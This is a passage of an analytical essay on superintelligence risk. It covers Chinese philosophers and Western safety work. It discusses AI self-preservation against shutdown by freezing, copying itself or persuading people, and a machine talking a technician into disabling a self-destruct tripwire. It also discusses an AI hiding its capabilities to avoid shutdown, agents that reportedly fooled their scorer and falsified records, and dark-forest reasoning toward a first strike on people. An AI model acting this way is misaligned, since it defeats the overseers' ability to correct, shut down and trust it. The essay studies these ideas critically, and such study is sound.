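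The philosophical break, in Yang's account, concerns knowledge. People learn through perception, memory, induction and the testimony of others. He says AI stores information without truly remembering it and at first depends on human data. Machines that learned directly from the physical world, or from contact with other species, could have knowledge that did not come from any human body. That may well be right, but such knowledge would not be entirely new, since bats already find their way by a sense people lack. It would be a larger change for people to rely on a non-human knower whose findings they could not check.

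The ontological break matters most to Yang. He thinks "upgrade of existence" suits ordinary AI but implies too much continuity for superintelligence, so he proposes "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃) instead. He takes the idea of a leap from Søren Kierkegaard, the Danish philosopher who wrote about Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son at God's command. People now trust AI conditionally, as a tool, but Yang suggests that they may be able to offer a superintelligence only unconditional trust.

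This is somewhat plausible as a prediction, because people who cannot check an answer can only accept or refuse it, but it would be reckless advice. Abraham believed he knew whom he was trusting, while the owners of a superintelligence would have no comparable assurance. If they couldn't check its decisions, they would have good reason to let it make fewer.

Yang also observes that nobody owes a discarded tool an explanation, whereas a superintelligence might respond to a shutdown by freezing, copying itself or talking people out of it. Omohundro's argument already implies that any capable system with a goal to protect would turn to copying and persuasion, whether or not it involves a leap of existence.

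Steady progress could still produce a break in kind. Yang compares the technical break to bubbles bursting in boiling water, which reaches the boil through steady heating. ShanghaiTech's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) (From AGI to ASI), a discussion note based on research at DeepMind, forecasts a series of AI-driven advances, slowed by shortages of data and energy, rather than a single intelligence explosion. Yang could accept that forecast and still say that the result would be a different kind of thing. In *人工智能发展如何抉择* (How to Choose a Path for AI), Wei Yidong (2025) adds a "quasi-minded" stage between machines without minds and machines with them. If that stage lasted long enough, it would be hard to say where Yang's break had occurred.

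The break matters for safety if it makes past experience unreliable. Engineers who have tested a hundred tools can usually predict something about the next one, but that experience may not help them if the next system is no longer a tool. Yang doesn't show that this will happen, and he describes the article as philosophical speculation that does not try to prove superintelligence possible. Yet *ASI: Minority Report* (2025), which he led, urged readers to treat superintelligence as an approaching reality, and conceded that few shared this view.

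### Superintelligence as an answer to ontological problems

Yang had focused on the threat of superintelligence, but early in 2026 he proposed in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* that it might resolve ontological problems as well as create them. He based this on a "functional interpretation", which explains superintelligence by what it could do. He also warned that critics who dismiss superintelligence as media hype overlook its ontological importance.

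Yang's 2025 article suggests that he means the great troubles of human existence that reason cannot solve. He compares a superintelligence to the god who suddenly enters a Greek play from outside and resolves the plot. But if human reason cannot solve a problem, people may be unable to tell a solution from a persuasive mistake. A few such troubles might have practical solutions that people could check, such as a way to prevent ageing, but a very capable tool could find those too.

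The two articles are also hard to reconcile. In the later one, Yang introduces superintelligence as the future stage of AI "from a continuous theory perspective", the perspective he had just criticised. He may only be granting it for the sake of argument, but defining superintelligence by its functions makes it look more like an instrument, which weakens his case for a leap.

### The Fudan report on risk

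The 2026 Fudan report bases a theory of risk on the ontological break. In the Chinese edition, Yang and colleagues distinguish empirical risks, such as misinformation, misuse and deception, from ontological risks, which are changes in how people live and exist. They associate ontological risks with superintelligence. Ontological risk differs from existential risk, because a change in how people exist might leave everyone alive and might even leave humanity's prospects intact.

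Ordinary risk assessment means identifying a danger, measuring its probability and severity, and then governing it. Yang and colleagues think none of these steps would work for superintelligence. They argue that the danger would have no clear boundary because it would develop as people and machines interacted, and that nobody could reasonably estimate its probability. Its effects would not simply add up, and it would be changing the people assessing it.

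Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an existing chatbot. In August 2025 a 36-year-old American man formed an emotional bond with Google's Gemini, and two months later took his own life. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues describe the relationship using Sloterdijk's theory of spheres, the shared spaces in which he thinks people take shape. A "bubble" is an intimate sphere, such as that between mother and child; a "globe" is a large one, such as a nation; and "foam" is modern society, in which people are both connected and isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that the man and the chatbot had formed a distorted bubble. They call dangers that develop inside such relationships "spherical risks".

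The case is good evidence that a relationship with an AI can do harm gradually, without any single malfunction. But Yang and colleagues themselves describe the chatbot as an algorithmic system without consciousness or moral agency, so the case does little to support the idea of a new kind of being. Researchers could also measure the risk by counting how often long conversations deepen a user's delusions and comparing one version of a model with the next. Yang and colleagues' claim about probability is more convincing for superintelligence, because nobody has observed one, but the same difficulty arises with any unprecedented technology.

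As a remedy, they propose an "intelligent contract" between humans and machines. They contrast it with a negative contract, such as an alliance that states join out of necessity and may leave once they are strong enough. Their own contract is positive, aiming at a good life for the society that humans and machines share. Software using a logic with four truth values instead of two would monitor ethical friction, suspend conflicts and pass them to people to decide.

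A superintelligence would be in much the same position as the state that had outgrown its alliance. A shared interest in the good life would keep it to the contract only if it really had that interest, and giving a machine that interest is the alignment problem again. The proposal also still partly treats AI as a tool, the view it is meant to replace. The Chinese edition defines the contract as one for achieving a good life with the help of intelligent tools, and people keep the final decision. Sun Kaiqi (2026) moves further from the tool view, calling for AI governance to be rebuilt around humans and AI as two subjects in balance.

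### A power grid run by a subject or by a tool

The ontological claim affects the risk of harm only if it changes how a superintelligence would behave. Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's power grid. It could be a subject with aims of its own, or only a tool pursuing a target its makers set. If it would do exactly the same thing in every situation either way, it is equally likely to cut off a hospital in both cases.

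In practice the engineers would not know how the system would behave in every situation, so its nature could be useful evidence. Suppose they put the risk of a serious failure at 1% a year if the system keeps its target, and at 10% if it can change the target. They think there is a one-in-five chance that it can. Their overall estimate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

The estimate depends on whether the system's target can change, whatever kind of thing the system is. It would rise to 10% on the discovery that the system was a subject and could certainly change its target, but it would rise just as much on the discovery of a training fault that let a mere tool's target drift.

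Most precautions would also be the same. The engineers would limit what the system could disconnect, keep manual switches and try it on a small town first. The exception is shutdown, because they could switch off a tool at the first odd reading and lose only electricity, but switching off a subject might wrong it. A cautious operator might then hesitate when a shutdown is most urgent, so regarding the system as a new being could make the grid less safe.

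AI could be dangerous even if it is only a tool. In *An Alternative Philosophical Interpretation Concerning AI*, Dai Maotang and Zhao Hongmei (2023) insist that AI is a tool whose overall intelligence cannot exceed that of humans. They still fear it, because people lose abilities when a technology helps them. For example, if AI ran the power grid perfectly for thirty years, there might be no engineer left who could run it by hand. Their claim that AI cannot exceed human intelligence is doubtful, but their worry about lost skills doesn't depend on it.

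The ontological claim matters most for deciding what counts as harm. Suppose a superintelligent system runs the power grid without failure, then runs the courts, schools and laboratories equally well. There are no accidents, and people stay healthy and comfortable, but they no longer decide anything important. Zhao would still see a crisis, because people would no longer make the rules. A Western writer could also classify this as an existential risk, on the grounds that humanity had permanently lost its prospects, but would first have to argue that those prospects include self-government. Zhao's ontology starts from that argument, though whether the change would be a loss is a separate question.

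### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of the terms in these arguments are European, and Zhao coined most of the rest.

| Term | Use in the argument | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Technology as an instrument | The view of AI that Yang rejects | Heidegger's essay on technology, which also questions it |
| Being thrown (被抛) | People find themselves inside intelligent systems | Heidegger |
| Being-with (共在) | People and AI share a form of existence | Heidegger, partly through Sloterdijk |
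| Leap | Superintelligence requires a new kind of trust | Kierkegaard |
| Bubble, globe, foam | Risk develops inside relationships | Sloterdijk |
| Subjecthood (主体性) | Humans may lose their position as the only subjects | Modern European philosophy, especially Kant |
| Upgrade of existence, ontological event, de-existence | Superintelligence changes or cancels human existence | Zhao |

Much of this vocabulary comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose ideas also appear well outside the debate on superintelligence. Shen and Hu's *AI 焦虑* (AI Anxiety, 2025) uses his distinction between fear and anxiety to interpret public worry about ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Wang and Ma instead used analytic philosophy, the dominant kind in English-speaking countries. They defended the possibility of conscious AI with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and so could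 occur in a brain or a computer.

By the dependence test, Yang and colleagues do not need much of their European vocabulary. They could say that people depend on systems they did not choose, rather than that people are "thrown" into intelligent systems, and they could replace the distorted "bubble" with a description of a lonely man whose chatbot had replaced his friends. Their conclusions would be just as strong. Subjecthood is harder to remove, because without the premise that being a subject is a special standing, humans would have nothing to lose in the case of the perfect grid.

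Zhao's terms are more than translations of European ones. In an imaginary dialogue between Zhao and the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Sun Xiangchen presents both as critics of the whole Western tradition of ontology who looked at it partly from outside. That makes Zhao an independent thinker about existence, but it doesn't give his argument about AI a Chinese premise. Zhou says the book vividly demonstrates the value of Chinese philosophy, but the Chinese concept he singles out is tianxia, which Zhao introduces after explaining the danger, as a way to control it.

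## Zhao's conditions for safety: energy, self-destruction and a world order

In 2018 Ding published a translation of an essay by Zhao about four near-term worries (self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons) and superintelligence, which Zhao considers an existential risk. He set minimum conditions for surviving superintelligence. Energy must be so abundant that humans and machines need not compete for it. The machine must carry a device that destroys it if it tries to change its own program. The world also needs a new kind of politics, a tianxia system. According to Zhou, Zhao called for self-destruct mechanisms and tianxia again in his 2022 book.

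Zhao defended tianxia in November 2019 before a critical audience of philosophers, who met at the Free University of Berlin to discuss the German edition of his book on it. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, contains parts of the discussion and Zhao's replies.

### Energy for humans and machines

The energy condition depends on the old idea that people do not fight over what everyone has in plenty. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody would have invented property if nature supplied every want without limit. Zhao gives extremely efficient solar power as an example of a plentiful energy source.

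Omohundro and Bostrom would agree that energy matters, because nearly any goal takes energy to pursue. Whether abundant energy would end competition between people and a machine depends on the machine's goal. If people need 20 units and the machine needs 30, any supply above 50 is enough for both. But no supply is enough for a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Suppose it starts with one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, and doubles its use every year. In its twenty-eighth year it would need more than all the sunlight that reaches the earth, and about 31 years later the whole output of the sun.

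A goal with an end point may not be safe either. The number of grains of sand on Boracay is finite, but a machine counting them could never be completely certain of its total and could always use more energy to check it. Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a machine meant to make exactly a million paperclips.

Abundant energy could still make fighting less worthwhile. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, roughly one part in 8,500 of the sunlight that reaches the earth. A machine that already had the rest would gain very little by taking the human share, so even small losses from fighting might deter it. But a superintelligence might be able to defeat people while losing almost nothing.

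A superintelligence might also have reasons other than energy to fight people, who occupy land and can switch machines off. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, point out that some of the goals a superhuman AI could pursue might require destroying humanity, and more electricity wouldn't make such a goal harmless. Fusion plants also add heat to the planet, so a machine that used them without limit would eventually make the earth too hot for people, however much fuel remained.

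Zhao doubts that abundance satisfies people. He told the Berlin meeting that good things are far scarcer than human desires, and that a world which followed the desires of the majority would end in exhaustion. He thinks people's wants, unlike their needs, have no limit. He also argues that a machine would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, and its wants would presumably be limitless too. The energy condition therefore works best for the machines Zhao fears least, those with modest needs.

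Wang and Ma instead use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI can live together in a harmonious society of several kinds of intelligence. Such an argument requires both sides to gain from cooperating. They can do so even when resources are scarce, but mutual gain becomes harder to achieve if one side no longer needs the other.

### A device that destroys the machine

Space agencies already put self-destruct devices on rockets so that a safety officer can blow up a rocket that goes off course. The kind of device Zhao wants would also need a record of the permitted program and a monitor to compare that record with the program actually running, so that it could destroy the system if the two differed.

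It is hard to decide which differences between two programs matter, even though finding the differences is easy. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and further training changes them. The machine could not learn in this way if the device forbade any change, but if the device allowed learning, the machine might acquire new aims through changes that each looked permissible. Nobody could simply protect the model's rules, because the model does not store them in a separate list.

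A machine could also leave its program unchanged and write and run a second program with different rules. A careful designer would forbid this too, but would then need to distinguish dangerous programs from the ordinary software that people want the machine to write.

The device suits Zhao's theory of danger better than Bostrom's. Zhao fears a self-aware machine that replaces its rules, and the device might go off as it does so. Bostrom's sand-counting machine would protect its goal from change, so it might never set off the device, even while taking resources that people need to live.

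Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, shares Zhao's concern about self-modification. Tang thinks present AI does not resist when people retrain or replace it, but that an AI able to reflect on its own thinking and modify itself would very likely try to control its surroundings. Under Zhao's regime, those surroundings would include the device and the engineers who maintain it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed "tripwires", tests that shut a system down when they detect signs of danger, such as an unexpected attempt to reach the internet. He thought they would be useful during development but was much less confident that they could contain a full superintelligence. Zhao's device is a tripwire that has only one trigger and shuts the system down permanently.

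Other Western researchers have tried to remove a machine's reason to resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues explained in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a machine has a reason to prevent a shutdown if it expects to achieve less afterwards, but that rewarding it too generously for shutting down gives it a reason to provoke one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered a partial solution in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which a robot is designed to satisfy its owner's preferences but is uncertain what they are.

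Suppose the robot thinks a certain action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it simply acts, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it lets the owner switch it off whenever the action would be bad, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, provided that the owner judges correctly. But it leaves the switch alone because it is uncertain and cares about the owner, and a machine that could rewrite itself might delete both features. Zhao's device could guard them, but only if engineers could find them inside the machine.

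Designers do not have to be cleverer than the machine in every respect. An ordinary computer user can encrypt a file so that the world's best mathematicians cannot read it. But a thief who can't break the encryption may still trick someone into revealing the password, and a superintelligence could similarly persuade a technician to disable the device. Even the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to fool their scorer.

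The device could also go off by mistake. If it destroyed the system running a country's power grid because of a harmless update, people would die. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance), uses the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for AI risk and recommends safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and redundancy. Chernobyl is also a warning about emergency devices, because the operators had disabled some of the reactor's safety systems for a test, and when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power briefly rose.

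An owner would therefore have reasons to leave the device out, and stronger reasons if its competitors had left it out too. Zhao's technical condition can be met only if someone has power over all the owners.

### Tianxia as a world constitution

The Zhou dynasty, which came to power about 3,000 years ago, ruled a network of dependent states from a royal domain at its centre and called the whole "all under heaven". Zhao takes from this the idea that politics should start from the world, whereas the Greeks started from the city. *A Political Philosophy of World* (Zhao, 2008) calls the present world a "non-world" because, although it is a single place geographically, it has no political institution that everyone accepts. Its states are therefore in constant danger of war, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people would be without a government.

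In Berlin, Zhao said he had long trusted Kant's theory of peace, until he decided that it works only between states with similar values and institutions. Under his alternative, each state would keep control of its domestic affairs, while a world constitution would cover problems that no state can solve alone, including nuclear weapons, climate change, gene technology and AI.

The constitution has three basic concepts. Internalization means that one shared system includes all people and states, so there are no outsiders to bear the harm. Relational rationality means giving priority to reducing mutual hostility over pursuing exclusive gain. Confucian improvement (孔子改善) means that one person's position improves if and only if everyone else's improves too. This is stricter than Pareto improvement in economics, which requires only that someone gains and nobody loses.

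These invented figures show how each standard would judge three decisions about an AI project:

| Decision | Company | Its workers | Farmers abroad | Pareto improvement | Confucian improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps all the gains | +10 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| The company shares a little | +100 | +1 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| A world authority bans the project | −10 | +5 | +5 | No | No |

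The last row is awkward for Zhao because a ban on a dangerous technology usually leaves somebody worse off, and Confucian improvement would not allow that without compensation. Zhao could answer that the ban should be compared with a catastrophe, in which the company would lose as well. But whether that answer works depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Confucian improvement offers no way to estimate that.

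Zhao proposes a voting scheme for this, which he calls "smart democracy". He adapts it from Jizi, a statesman said to have advised the founders of the Zhou dynasty. Jizi gave one vote each to the ruler, the ministers and the people, and two to divination, which people then trusted as a form of knowledge. A plan failed if both divinations were unfavourable, even if all three human parties supported it. Zhao drops the ruler and the ministers and replaces divination with a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars. The people would decide what is desirable, and the committees would decide what is feasible.

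The scheme would let the committees veto a popular but dangerous AI project. This safeguard is somewhat plausible, because voters may want the benefits of a new machine without understanding its risks. But Zhao replaces diviners with scientists because people now trust science more. If a superintelligence came to know more than the scientists, the same reasoning would support giving it the scientists' votes.

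Zhao told Neuhäuser, a philosopher from Dortmund, that tianxia would probably depend on several new technologies, including controlled nuclear fusion, quantum technology and AI. If tianxia needs advanced AI, and advanced AI is safe only under tianxia, people will have to live with advanced AI for a time before tianxia exists to make it safe.

### Enforcing a ban

Bostrom had argued for stronger world government without drawing on the Zhou dynasty. He uses "singleton" for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own position, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity gains much more ability to police individuals and coordinate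 states. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that destroys the civilization that made it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but nobody knows how to undo an invention.

Zhao and Bostrom agree that separate states cannot manage a danger of this kind, but only Bostrom describes what enforcement might involve. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers intervene when software detects a forbidden activity. He offers this as an extreme illustration, not a plan. A ban on superintelligence might need less surveillance, at least while training a powerful model requires a huge data centre, which is much easier to find than a small laboratory growing a virus.

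Müller, a philosopher from Dresden, pressed Zhao on this point in the Berlin debate. She used Rousseau's story of a hunt, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone but all must cooperate to catch a deer. The hunters all do better if they cooperate, but one who doubts the others will take the hare. She asked whether Zhao's system would need a central power to punish defectors, or could rely on altruism or spontaneous cooperation.

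Zhao replied that altruism is too rare and too fragile. He said stable rules come from either mature custom or a strong authority, and that he trusted neither political authority nor the masses. He admitted he was not wise enough to offer a practical strategy.

For AI, the answer depends on what each country expects to gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose two countries would each score 3 if both paused and 1 if both kept building. If a country that built alone would score only 2, because the machine would endanger it too, each would want to pause as long as it trusted the other to pause, and inspections might be enough. If a country that built alone would score 4, each would be tempted to cheat even when it was sure the other had paused. A country that followed relational rationality would resist the temptation, but it would lose if the other country did not. Pfannkuche, of Kassel, also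 asked what relational rationality adds, since self-interested people who want others to trust them already have a reason to keep their word.

Neuhäuser objected that companies make up more than two-thirds of the world's 200 largest economic entities, yet Zhao's system had no place for them. Zhao agreed that the point was important and said that he had not studied companies enough. This gap is serious because Zhao wants tianxia partly to control capital, and it matters even more for AI than for world politics in general because companies build the most advanced AI.

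Agreement about the danger does not solve the problem of enforcement either. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, described officials and scientists from China, the United States and Europe nodding as neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned a Shanghai conference that AI might threaten human survival. Dong thought this apparent consensus hid a deep paradox in how the world governs AI.

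### Consent and the abuse of power

Zhao bases the authority of tianxia on the "hearts of the people" (民心), which he distinguishes from what people say they want. Pfannkuche found this circular. A system is legitimate if everyone agrees to it. Unanimity is impossible, so people settle for a majority. But Zhao thinks majorities choose badly, so he appeals to what would be good for everyone and would therefore win everyone's agreement. That brings him back to the unanimity he had given up. Zhao accepted the criticism and replied that circular reasoning may be unavoidable in philosophy and is not always a mistake.

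Pfannkuche wanted minorities to have freedom of movement and different laws in different regions. This could work for marriage or schooling, but not for superintelligence, because one region that allowed it could endanger all the others. A ban would therefore have to bind people who had never agreed to it, which makes the question of who decides more urgent. Celikates, of the Free University, said that defining the common good is a political dispute, which Zhao could not settle by assuming the answer. Zhao replied that his three concepts are political and don't depend on any ethical doctrine. But this reply gives a country that wants the technology no reason to accept the committee's verdict.

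Gosepath, also of the Free University, was more worried about domination. If one member of the system were much stronger than the rest, it might find it rational to keep ruling them, and could give each a small benefit to keep them quiet. Confucian improvement would not rule this out, as the company's +100 in the table shows. He also distrusted the Confucian assumption that a father knows what is best for his family and a ruler for his people. Zhao agreed about hierarchy and said he wanted to remove it from the old theory. In response to Liu Cixin's question of how to act in a universe without morality, he added that morality exists only where everyone is weak, and he agreed with Nietzsche that only the weak need it. By that reasoning, neither a superintelligence nor an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project on earth would need morality.

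Sun Xiangchen objected on historical grounds that the Zhou kings ruled effectively for only 275 years, and that the empires that followed used the name of tianxia to cover despotism. Zhao answered that the political model had lasted about 800 years, and that the idea mattered more than the history. He said that the concept belongs to the Zhou but the theory is his own invention. The failures of the Zhou kings therefore do not count against his theory, but he also cannot use their successes as evidence that a world authority would work.

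Zhao sees that a world authority could abuse its power. In Berlin he said that he could already hear the footsteps of a new despotism that would rule through technology. Bostrom, too, acknowledged that the powers needed to prevent a catastrophe could support a permanent tyranny. Neither has a convincing way to remove a world authority that abuses its power. Zhao's committees are supposed to be independent of governments and parties, but he does not explain who would protect them from the authority they advise.

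Other Chinese writers draw the opposite lesson from technological danger. In *智人性与加速问题* (Sapiensity and the Problem of Acceleration), the sociologist Zhao Dingxin (2026) proposes preventing social power from becoming too concentrated. He calls the proposal utopian, but thinks it may be the only consistent way to keep human creations from carrying humanity away. The political theorist Ren Jiantao joined Zhao Tingyang in a written forum, *Free Discussions on the New Tianxia Doctrine* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018), whose editors asked what role universal technology would play in the theory. According to Reading the China Dream, a website that translates Chinese intellectuals, Ren sees more and better democracy as the only solution to the risks of new technology, in both China and the West.

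### The conditions without their Chinese vocabulary

The dependence test leaves Zhao's energy condition and self-destruct device unchanged, because neither relies on a Chinese premise. Hume could have proposed the energy condition, and a rocket engineer could have suggested the device. The device is the more useful of the two, at least as one safeguard among several.

Tianxia loses more, but the need for a world authority remains. That need follows from the claims that superintelligence would endanger everyone and that separate states cannot control it. Zhao describes states' inability to control it in Hobbes's terms, and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from his urn metaphor. Zhao was writing about tianxia years before he applied it to AI, so he is unlikely to have taken the idea from Western writing on AI risk.

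The authority's design depends on the Chinese premises. Without Jizi, there is no obvious reason to have two committees with a veto, although John Stuart Mill also wanted to give educated people extra votes. Without Confucian improvement, the authority could allow a technology that helped some people and left others where they were. The Chinese premises therefore affect how the authority would govern AI, although they do not establish that anyone needs the authority.

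Zhao's principle that tianxia leaves nobody outside could make the greatest difference. He applies it to all people and all states, and he defines politics as the art of turning enemies into friends. If a superintelligence became a subject, as he expects, he would have to decide whether it belonged inside the system. If it did, its interests would have to count under Confucian improvement, and it would be hard to justify a device that destroyed it for changing its mind. If it were left outside, it would be the kind of permanent enemy that tianxia is supposed to eliminate.

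## The "dark forest" argument and its use for conflict with AI

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the middle volume of a trilogy about an alien invasion, a sociologist named Luo Ji works out why nobody on Earth has heard from another civilization. Each civilization is like a hunter creeping through a dark forest, who shoots anyone he meets because he can't tell who is friendly. Afra Wang (2025) reports that phrases from the trilogy, including "dark forest law" and "chain of suspicion", are now common shorthand in Chinese boardrooms and policy circles. The argument also seems to apply to superintelligence. If people and a machine could not verify each other's intentions, each might think it safer to attack first.

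### From two axioms to a first strike

Changkun Ou, who researches how people interact with AI, reconstructs the argument in his blog post *Dark Forest Theory* and checks the mathematics with proof software. He quotes the novel's two axioms, that "survival is the primary need of civilization" and that "civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant".

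Liu adds two more ideas. The "chain of suspicion" is the endless series of doubts between two civilizations, A and B, that have found each other. A cannot be sure that B is friendly, and even if B is friendly, A cannot be sure that B thinks A is friendly, and so on. The "technological explosion" is the possibility that a less advanced civilization will overtake a more advanced one in less time than the two need to exchange messages.

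The conclusion follows in six steps:

1. Civilizations that keep expanding will eventually want the same matter, so each is a possible threat to the others.
2. A civilization that finds another cannot tell whether it is hostile. A message of peace doesn't help, because a hostile civilization would send one too.
3. Even a friendly civilization might attack out of fear.
4. Waiting for better evidence is risky even if the other civilization is weak, since it may be strong by the time the evidence arrives.
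5. Survival comes before everything else, so the civilization that finds another should destroy it at once.
6. Every civilization can work this out, so every civilization hides.

Ou shows that the two axioms alone do not imply this conclusion. Civilizations that satisfied both could still live in peace if they could check each other's intentions, if some authority punished those that broke treaties, if attacks rarely succeeded, or if they dealt with each other often. In the novel, the distances between stars make most of these conditions unlikely. Finite matter gives civilizations something to fight about, but Ou's formal version never uses it, because the fear of an attack is already a reason to attack.

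### A worked example

Suppose two civilizations have found each other. Striking first costs 10 and always succeeds, peaceful contact is worth 20, and suffering a strike costs 100. The other side strikes with probability p. A civilization that waits can expect

20 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 20 − 120p.

A civilization that strikes gets −10 whatever the other side intended. Striking is therefore better when p is above 0.25. If peaceful contact were worth 200, waiting would be worth 200 − 300p, and striking would be better only when p was above 0.7. So two civilizations can tolerate much more suspicion when they have a lot to offer each other.

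These figures give survival less weight than Liu's axiom, which puts it above everything else. If a civilization lost a million by being struck and still gained 20 from peaceful contact, it would do better to strike once p exceeded about 3 in 100,000.

The chain of suspicion can raise p even if nothing has happened between the two sides. For example, in a hypothetical group of 100 civilizations that meet at random, 15 are hostile and strike whatever they find. Another 15 are friendly but expect to gain nothing from contact, so by the same arithmetic they strike if p is above 0.1. The remaining 70 are friendly and expect contact to be worth 20, so they strike if p is above 0.25.

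| Round of reasoning | Civilizations that would strike | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 15 hostile ones | 0.15 |
| 2 | Also the 15 that expect nothing from contact | 0.30 |
| 3 | Also the 70 that expect 20 | 1.00 |

After three rounds everyone strikes, although 85 of the 100 would have preferred peace. But if the 70 expected contact to be worth 200, they would not strike at 0.30, and the chain would stop there.

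Ou writes the chain as a formula. If h is the share of hostile civilizations, r is the current estimate of the chance of attack, and F(r) is the share of friendly civilizations that would strike at that estimate, then

next r = h + (1 − h) × F(r).

In the table, h is 0.15 and 15 of the 85 friendly civilizations strike in the second round, which gives 0.15 + 0.85 × 15/85 = 0.30. Ou finds that suspicion climbs to certainty for every h above zero if friendly civilizations' breaking points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that some strike when they are hardly afraid at all. Liu's axioms don't imply such a spread, and without it suspicion may not reach certainty. For example, if all friendly civilizations have the same breaking point, either none of them strikes or all of them do.

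### Strikes that can fail

The example is too favourable to the attacker, because real attacks sometimes fail. Ou assumes that a strike succeeds with probability q, and that a failed strike reveals the attacker to its target, which strikes back with the same chance of success. If strikes succeed 60% of the time, a civilization that strikes first has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of dying, while one that waits has a 0.6 × r chance. It should wait unless r is above 0.4, however much it values survival, because both choices put its survival at risk. In general, the threshold for r is close to 1 − q when the loss from launching a strike is small compared with the loss from extinction.

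With fallible strikes, peace and war can both be stable. Suppose 10% of civilizations are hostile. If the friendly ones all wait, r is 0.1 and none of them has a reason to change. If they all strike, r is 1 and again none has a reason to change. A newcomer that didn't know which to expect, and gave each an even chance, would put r at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and strike, because that is above 0.4. More generally, Ou finds that striking is the safer guess when q is more than half the share of friendly civilizations, or 45% in this example.

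These changes weaken Liu's advice to hide much less than his advice to shoot. Hiding makes sense if some civilizations are hostile, broadcasting makes them more likely to find the sender, and extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact. In one of Ou's simulations, a hundred civilizations copied the strategies of survivors. The share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in all twelve runs, but striking nearly died out too, because most of the victims had never noticed the attacker and so posed no immediate threat to it.

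Striking worked better in a second simulation, where civilizations grew at different speeds. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68% of those they found that were at most a fifth their size, 1% of those about their own size, and none that were larger. When Ou made a strike take a hundred times more resources, strikes almost stopped. He says the simulations illustrate the argument and are not evidence about the universe, which seems right, since he chose the settings.

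### People and an AI instead of two civilizations

An AI need not put its survival first. Bostrom's sand-counting machine would accept its own destruction if a better counter would replace it. The axiom about growth also holds only for machines whose goals more resources would always serve. These differences are not very reassuring, because a machine that needs to survive to do its work still has a reason to treat anyone who can switch it off as a threat.

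The analogy is weakest where Liu's argument depends on distance. Two civilizations four light years apart must wait eight years for a reply, whereas a chatbot replies in seconds. It also runs in a known location under some country's laws, and its makers can run a thousand copies of it and observe them in invented situations. A superintelligence would begin under similar conditions, though it might escape them.

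People and language models also share an origin, unlike people and aliens. In a 2018 talk that the news site Huanqiu reported under the title *科幻作家刘慈欣* (The Science Fiction Writer Liu Cixin), Liu said that civilizations on earth could communicate and mix because they all belonged to one species. He thought humans might differ more from aliens than from a blade of grass. A language model doesn't belong to any species, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can at least discuss what people want. That makes misunderstanding less likely but doesn't guarantee peace, since most wars have been between people who understood each other well enough.

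Inspecting an AI is difficult because it might behave well only while someone is watching. Liu said in the same talk that a machine would be truly intelligent if it could pass Turing's test but pretended to fail. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified records of their own conduct, though investigators could still reconstruct much of what happened. An AI would find it even harder to inspect people, because it could not run copies of its operators to see when they would switch it off. Their promises not to do so would be as easy to fake as an alien's message of peace.

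People and AI systems interact constantly, which lets each build a reputation with the other. But reputation helps only while neither side can end the relationship in a single move, such as a machine disabling humanity or people permanently deleting the machine, because a good reputation would be worth nothing afterward. The trilogy also describes a peace based on deterrence. Luo Ji stops the invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of the invaders' planet, which would also reveal Earth's, and the two sides coexist for about sixty years. A similar threat against a superintelligence would work only if the superintelligence could not disarm it.

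Liu's hunters are alone, but there would probably be several advanced AI systems with different owners. Ou finds that allies and witnesses both make a first strike less attractive, because the attacker may face retaliation from those who saw the strike. The risk of retaliation from other AI systems, as well as from armies, might therefore deter an AI system from attacking people. But AI systems can also ally with each other, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so it isn't obvious that people would form the larger alliance.

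The technological explosion is the part of the dark forest argument that fits AI best. Good described much the same idea, which he called an intelligence explosion, more than forty years before Liu. When Ou removed sudden jumps in capability from his second simulation, the share of discovered civilizations struck by non-hostile ones fell from 36% to 18%. A government that expected an AI to overtake it within a month would have a strong reason to shut the AI down right away. That would give an AI that foresaw the shutdown a strong reason to seem less capable than it was.

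If the dark forest argument applies to AI, the first behaviour to expect from a weak machine is hiding its abilities, because it would probably lose if it attacked. By hiding them, it might survive until it was strong, while its owners thought they had nothing to fear. The precautions against this are fairly ordinary, such as slower growth and tests that a machine cannot easily fail on purpose.

### Liu Cixin on AI

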